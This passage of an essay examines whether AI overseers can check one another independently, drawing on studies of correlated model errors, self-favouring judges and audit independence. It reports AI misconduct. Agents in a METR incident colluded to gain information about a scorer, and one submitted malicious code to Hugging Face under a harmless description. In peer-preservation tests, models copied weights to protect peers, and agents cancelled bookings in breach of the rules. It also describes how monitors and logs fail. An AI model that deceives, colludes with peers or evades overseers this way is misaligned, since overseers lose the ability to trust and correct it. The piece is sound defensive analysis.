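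Most of them also had something to gain. METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so self-interest does not explain everything. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

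The incident is weak evidence about the effects of lineage because there were no agents from another developer for comparison. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not run new experiments on the internal model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. METR suggests that the agents understood remarkably terse messages perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, shared lineage would have made cooperation easier without making the agents any more loyal.

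For the investigation itself, METR used a related overseer, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material and found that it would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" in the transcript. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the submission.

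In comments on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers objected to this choice of model, and one asked whether METR could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, and it thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But this compares people with AI, so it doesn't show whether an unrelated model would have made fewer errors. Language models may tend to accept the viewpoint of whatever they read, whoever wrote it. Giving the same transcripts to an unrelated model would help to settle this.

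### What could explain the leniency?

Familiar writing probably explains much of the preference for relatives. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as high a probability, on average, to each small piece of text in their own family's answers as in other families'. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so the familiar wording may not have caused the preference. But Li and colleagues also reduced favouritism by rewriting answers, and Chae and colleagues found no favouritism in their unlabelled test, where every model used the same ready-made sentences.

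A model rates the same bug fix more highly when the fix is its own earlier turn, and familiarity cannot explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues compare this with people's tendency to defend decisions they have already made. They do not know the mechanism, but they note that the result looks like collusion even though the models were very unlikely to be scheming. A model may therefore be partial even if it shows no sign of scheming.

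Potter and colleagues consider role-play as one possible explanation for why models protect their peers. An invented company, a trusted colleague and an approaching shutdown could prompt a model to continue a familiar kind of story. When the researchers repeated some of the tests in software that companies use to run agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights, but the company and the peer were still fictional. A better test would place the same choice in ordinary work, without a dramatic story, and check whether the model treats the situation as real in its reasoning.

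Another possibility is that models learned to avoid harm in safety training and apply the lesson too widely. The similar treatment of human employees supports this, as do Claude Haiku 4.5's ethical objections. Researchers could test it by changing what happens after a failing grade. If the peer would only be corrected and carry on working, a model concerned about harm should grade honestly, while one that favours familiar writing should still be too generous.

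Shared goals best explain the July incident, since nearly all the agents whose reasons METR classified were seeking information about the scorer. Roman senators who judged governors of their own rank had a similar reason to be lenient. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some agents a task whose score did not depend on the others' success, or by rewarding them for reporting misconduct. If those agents reported an attack and the rest did not, that would suggest goals matter more than lineage.

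Researchers could test the effect of kinship itself by borrowing Chae and colleagues' method of separating the true author from the stated one. They would give an overseer work from a copy of itself or from an unrelated model, and independently vary which of the two it was told had written the work. If the overseer were more lenient when told that the author was its copy, its belief about kinship would be the cause, and hiding the author's identity should help. If it were more lenient when the author really was its copy, whatever it had been told, familiar writing would be the likelier cause, and using an overseer from another lineage should help. If it were equally lenient in every case, neither remedy would work.

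## What would make AI overseers independent enough to check one another?

The usual proposal is to have another company's model do the checking. It starts from different weights and its makers trained it differently, so it should have different weaknesses. Polybius relied on a similar difference when he expected the commons to resist a vice that tempted a king. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using a different developer's model makes errors only slightly less alike.

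### Overseers from different developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random guessing. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

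Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a good exam question includes a tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. Knowing why some pairs of models agree more than others is more useful. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a pair's agreement on wrong answers. The last row combines the separate estimates for the two models' accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
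|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy affected how often models agreed about six times as much as having the same developer did. If a company replaces a related overseer with an equally accurate one from another developer, agreement will probably fall by a few points. If it also chooses the most accurate models available, it may lose that gain.

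Choosing models from different developers also doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

They also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error, but a good applicant whom one model ranked low had a poor chance with the rest.

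Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of false claims that two overseers both accept, which is closer to oversight. They used 15 open-weight models from five families. For each model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true, and they fitted the probes by two methods.

| Method | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Shared misses, same family | Shared misses, different families |
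|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing different families made errors less alike with both methods, but shared misses fell slightly with one and rose slightly with the other. The formula for two overseers shows how this can happen. Take two related overseers that each miss 10% of bad actions, with a correlation of 0.36:

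0.10 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.090 = 4.2%

An equally good outsider, with a correlation of 0.26, brings the shared misses down:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.26 × 0.090 = 3.3%

But if the outsider misses 15%, the gain disappears:

0.10 × 0.15 + 0.26 × 0.107 = 4.3%

Something similar happened in the experiment. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, shared misses stayed at 8.4% with logistic regression and still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the other method. Among pairs of similar size, they no longer detected a clear benefit with either method, though few such pairs remained.

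The models judged short factual claims, so the exact figures may not apply to an overseer that watches an agent. The spread between pairs is probably the most useful finding. Shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a one-point difference between families looks minor. A developer would do better to measure how a particular pair of overseers fails than to choose by family.

Using an overseer from a different model family may still reduce favouritism within a family, but not the wider leniency that models showed towards any peer in the peer-preservation experiments.

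### Control, components and evidence

Independence requires more than a different model. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose giving every audit of an AI agent three grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the audited system? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system |
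| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before anyone seals it |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

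The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 3 for control, but 0 overall if it ran the audited company's model on reports that the system wrote about itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report can attack whichever part is weakest. A captured auditor will sign anything, a related model may miss whatever the audited model missed, and false records can support any story. The grade for components cannot exceed 1 if the company does not disclose the model's lineage. Anthropic's practice of having older Claude models watch newer ones would probably get 1 for components and 1 for control.

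They illustrate the scale with an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. A supplier might hide an instruction in a note to stop the agent raising an alarm, or an employee might rewrite the agent's log afterwards. An internal team using a second agent from the same family and ordinary logs would report 5.9% of the faults caused by hidden instructions that the original agent had missed, and would never detect a rewritten log. An outside firm using a different model, a fixed program for matching invoices and sealed records would report at least 77.3% of the faults of each kind they considered.

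These percentages rest on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, including the 90% common-cause share for a same-family auditor and a new assumption that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Within the ranges they consider plausible, the 5.9% could be as low as 2.0% or as high as 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the fixed program helps only with the faults it can check directly. The zero for rewritten logs doesn't depend on either value, because it follows from the assumption that an ordinary log shows no sign of the change.

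They acknowledge that the weakest-link rule is flawed because a 2 for control need not be worth the same as a 2 for components. In their model, an internal team with an unrelated auditor and sealed records gets an overall grade of 1 but finds at least 51.6% of each kind of fault. An audit with three 2s gets a higher grade but finds as little as 45.8%. The rule is good for spotting a fatal weakness but poor for choosing between two decent audits.

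On this scale, the seals on a Greek official's accounts would count towards evidence, but they could not make up for like-minded witnesses.

The remaining remedies restore different parts of Polybius's mechanism.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Not seeing | One part holds something that another lacks |
| Checks without a learned model | Not seeing | The parts have different vices |
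| Planted faults | Either, by revealing it | Fear of discovery |
| Testing by rival developers | Not acting, and some not seeing | A motive to obstruct |
| Auditors or courts that can stop a system | Not acting | A power whose consent the others need |

### Different evidence

One AI overseer could read an agent's account of its work while another inspected the files the agent had changed. If the account were false, inspecting the files would be more useful than having many more overseers read the same account.

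Developers can also use probes, which read a model's internal activations. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced two models' yes-or-no answers with probes, the share of false claims that both missed fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the probes' greater accuracy. The rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison also favoured the probes because they had been trained on labelled examples. The study compared two probes with two models' answers, so it leaves open whether one of each would make a better pair.

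Overseers gain little from separate evidence if the agent they watch wrote all of it. If an agent deletes a file and omits this from its log, it can deceive every overseer that reads the log. Sealed records address this. A system signs each record as it creates it, and an outside witness keeps a short code calculated from the records. If anyone later edits the records, the code will no longer match. The strongest version also proves which program produced the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider some of the techniques for proving this not yet ready for the largest models, and those that are ready require trusting the hardware's maker.

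Sealed records can still be incomplete. A company that checked 3,413 public web addresses found that 74 of the pages it retrieved were exactly at its tool's size limit, so the tool had probably cut them off. A seal on such a record would still be valid, and an overseer might approve the page without seeing the end of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

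### Checks that use no learned model

A fixed program has no training lineage, and an agent cannot persuade it. It may also be simple enough for a person to read. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared such a program with AI judges on 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers.

In one conversation, an airline's agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the rules did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the AI judge passed it. Im's program, which did not read the conversation, checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred, and it flagged the cancellation.

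Two people reviewed 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The ordinary judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the conversation it saw. A judge using the strongest model passed 6. When Im also gave that judge the company's rules, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. The program caught all 11 without that extra help.

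The program's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a case among the 11 only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is what the program detects. The judges' failures are better evidence, because the forbidden changes were plainly visible in the tool calls they could read. But every agent and judge came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from this study whether their common lineage caused the judges' failures.

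The program did much worse on a broader test. The two reviewers found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about whether to change the data. The program caught 24 of these, while the ordinary judge caught between 6 and 9. The program would also pass an agent that refunded the wrong amount, because it doesn't check what the change contains.

The main drawback is that someone must state in advance when a change should happen. This is manageable for cancelling flights but much harder for an open-ended research task. The best objection, which Wentworth made about planning for known failures, is that the program catches only what its writer thought of. In the records of web addresses, 298 pages changed between visits, but 294 stayed the same length. A check that compared lengths would have missed nearly all the changes, however independent it was of any AI model.

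Fixed checks are therefore best for the few actions that must never happen without permission, such as deleting a customer's records. For those actions, they can work like a tribune's veto if the agent being checked cannot switch them off. As with AI overseers, though, the agent and its check can share a mistake about the rules if the same person writes the agent's instructions and the program that checks it.

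### Planted faults

Developers can test how well overseers work together by planting known faults and directly measuring how often the overseers miss the same ones. This works even if nobody knows the models' lineage.

Suppose a developer plants 200 faults and its first overseer misses 30. The developer then tests two candidates for a second overseer. Candidate A misses 20 faults, including 15 that the first overseer also missed. Candidate B misses 40, but only 9 of those are among the first overseer's 30. Candidate B is the better partner even though it misses more faults on its own, because the pair would leave 9 faults undetected instead of 15. Comparing model families might have led the developer to the same choice, but only the test measures the benefit.

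The test must also include good actions, because an overseer that objects to everything will catch every planted fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish false alarms alongside detections. They also recommend generating the tests with a different system from the one under audit. A model that writes faults to test an overseer from its own lineage may leave out the kinds that neither can recognise.

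Planted faults can show whether an overseer reports the faults it notices, as well as whether it notices them. A tester could plant a clear fault, confirm from the overseer's analysis that it noticed the fault, and check whether it reported it. But the test has to include whatever might make the overseer lenient. The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured largely disappears when a model reviews another model's work. Testers therefore need faults that each model has made itself, which take longer to collect than a standard set.

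Polybius describes no close equivalent to planted faults. A consul accounted for his year after the damage was done, whereas a planted fault can expose a weak overseer before a real fault reaches it. The method loses its value if models recognise the tests, and some models in the peer-preservation experiments behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching. Developers can make planted faults look like ordinary work and change them often, but that takes more effort. Even then, doing well on these tests shows only that an overseer catches faults someone knew how to plant.

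### Testing by rival developers

A competitor has a reason to look for faults and report them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) said both companies had relaxed some external safeguards so the tests could run.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, so the exercise did more to confirm known problems than to find new ones. But OpenAI valued some of Anthropic's tests because they covered less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing.

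The exercise still used AI overseers. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude models performed about as well as o3 only after researchers allowed for the automatic grader's errors. Neither company could block the other's releases, since the models were already public, but each could embarrass the other, much as a Spartan king could report his colleague.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had later come close to a further agreement. They got as far as drawing up contracts before abandoning the talks for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

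Ehsan describes several reasons companies might avoid testing one another's models. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, which is normally a trade secret. A written warning also creates legal risk for a company that releases its model anyway. Elon Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A company can avoid this risk by not taking part, so Ehsan thinks voluntary testing is unstable and a rule for everyone would be fairer. A tester could also train its own model on the other model's answers (distillation). This would harm the competitor and give the two companies' models more lineage in common, making each a worse check on the other.

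The most serious objection is that competitors may reach an agreement with one another. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight in September 2026. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the companies had been working together on safety for weeks and did not need an exemption from competition law, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

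Companies can cooperate on standards without colluding, and common tests could well be better than each company's own. But rivals can also join forces, as Pompey and Crassus did with Caesar. Companies that certify one another may gain more from keeping newcomers out than from exposing each other's faults. Even honest companies would all miss whatever their common tests left out. Testing by competitors is safer when someone outside the group can see the results and add more tests.

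### People with the power to stop a system

Overseers are of little use if the company can ignore them. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that a company judging its own system is not governing it at all, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. Sawaf adds that outside regulators mostly depend on what the companies choose to show them. Bank supervisors and drug regulators, by contrast, can look inside the organisations they oversee. He proposes a separate system of judgement that monitors an AI model as it runs, is outside the developer's control, and leaves its decisions open to inspection.

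The comparison with a referee sets too strict a standard for finding faults, since companies find many of their own. It is much more persuasive when applied to the decision to stop a profitable system. Similarly, the tribune's veto was valuable partly because the senate did not appoint him.

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) suggests a court inside the AI company, with five to seven full-time staff who would interpret the written rules for its models. Users and the model itself could flag doubtful cases. The court would publish its reasoning, and the company would use the rulings to train later models. This would give overseers a way to settle disagreements, which Polybius never supplied for his three powers in peacetime.

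Darmon and Reed put the court inside the company because judges need technical knowledge and outsiders cannot change a model's weights. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions about social media posts. It decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and the company could reject its recommendations. But on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an internal court would normally score 1 for control. Its members could lose their jobs for ruling against a product their employer wants to sell. And if models are trained on the court's rulings, one mistaken ruling could pass to every later model, including the overseers.

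Outside auditors only partly avoid the first problem if the company pays them and decides what they may see. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are using outside evaluators more, amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also faced criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Two evaluators with these ties may have learned to worry about the same dangers, so the second could add less than it appears to, although the ties do not show that either has overlooked anything.

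Human judgement is also slow and inconsistent. Im's two reviewers read the same rules and the same conversations, yet agreed in only 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied. After they discussed what compliance meant and judged again, they agreed in 74%. One was Im himself and the other worked for the same organisation, so reviewers with no connection to each other might have disagreed more.

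The power to stop a system needs limits. For example, an auditor might be able to halt a release for a fixed number of days while a court decides. The company would need the auditor's consent, and the auditor would need access from the company, which is the sort of mutual need Polybius had in mind. The auditor would need a legal right to that access, or the company could end the arrangement by refusing it.

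### When people read what an AI tells them

All of this assumes that people form their own view of the evidence. Most auditors can't read thousands of transcripts, so they ask a model to summarize them. If that model misses a fault, the person who signs the report will probably miss it too. METR found this risk in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where its AI reader often accepted the attacking agents' point of view.

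Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure of 5.9% describes this situation. In their model, the human team only passes on what a same-family agent has found. Out of 1,000 faults that the first agent missed, the second finds 99 and the team reports 59. If the team instead opened a random tenth of the original records and recognised four-fifths of the faults in them, it would find about 80. The four-fifths is an assumption, but the example shows how a small amount of direct reading can reveal more faults than a complete summary by a related model.

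Im's study shows that a bad summary can undermine a check. He tested safeguards in which a model reviewed the agent's proposed changes before they went through. Without the safeguards, forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations, and adding them made no statistically significant difference. In the cases he traced, the reviewing model rejected valid requests because its summary left out facts such as the status of an order or whether the customer had proved their identity. A person given only that summary would have had no better basis for a decision.

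Choosing which cases people see has a similar effect. In Darmon and Reed's proposal, AI would sort the complaints and select a few for the court, though the judges would decide which of those to accept. A model that is confidently wrong about a rule would have no reason to treat the case as doubtful. The case might still reach the court if many users complained, but users would not complain about a harm they cannot see.

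Ghanem and Al-Bander require a named person with authority to withhold approval, and they count someone who repeats a check by hand as sharing no components with the AI. That independence covers only the checks the person has repeated. Models can help people decide what to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out claims that two probes had probably both accepted by mistake. Of the tenth of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. It did much worse on types of claim it had not trained on, so an auditor who relied on it alone could miss an unfamiliar fault. At least some of the records people read should therefore be drawn at random, without any model's influence.
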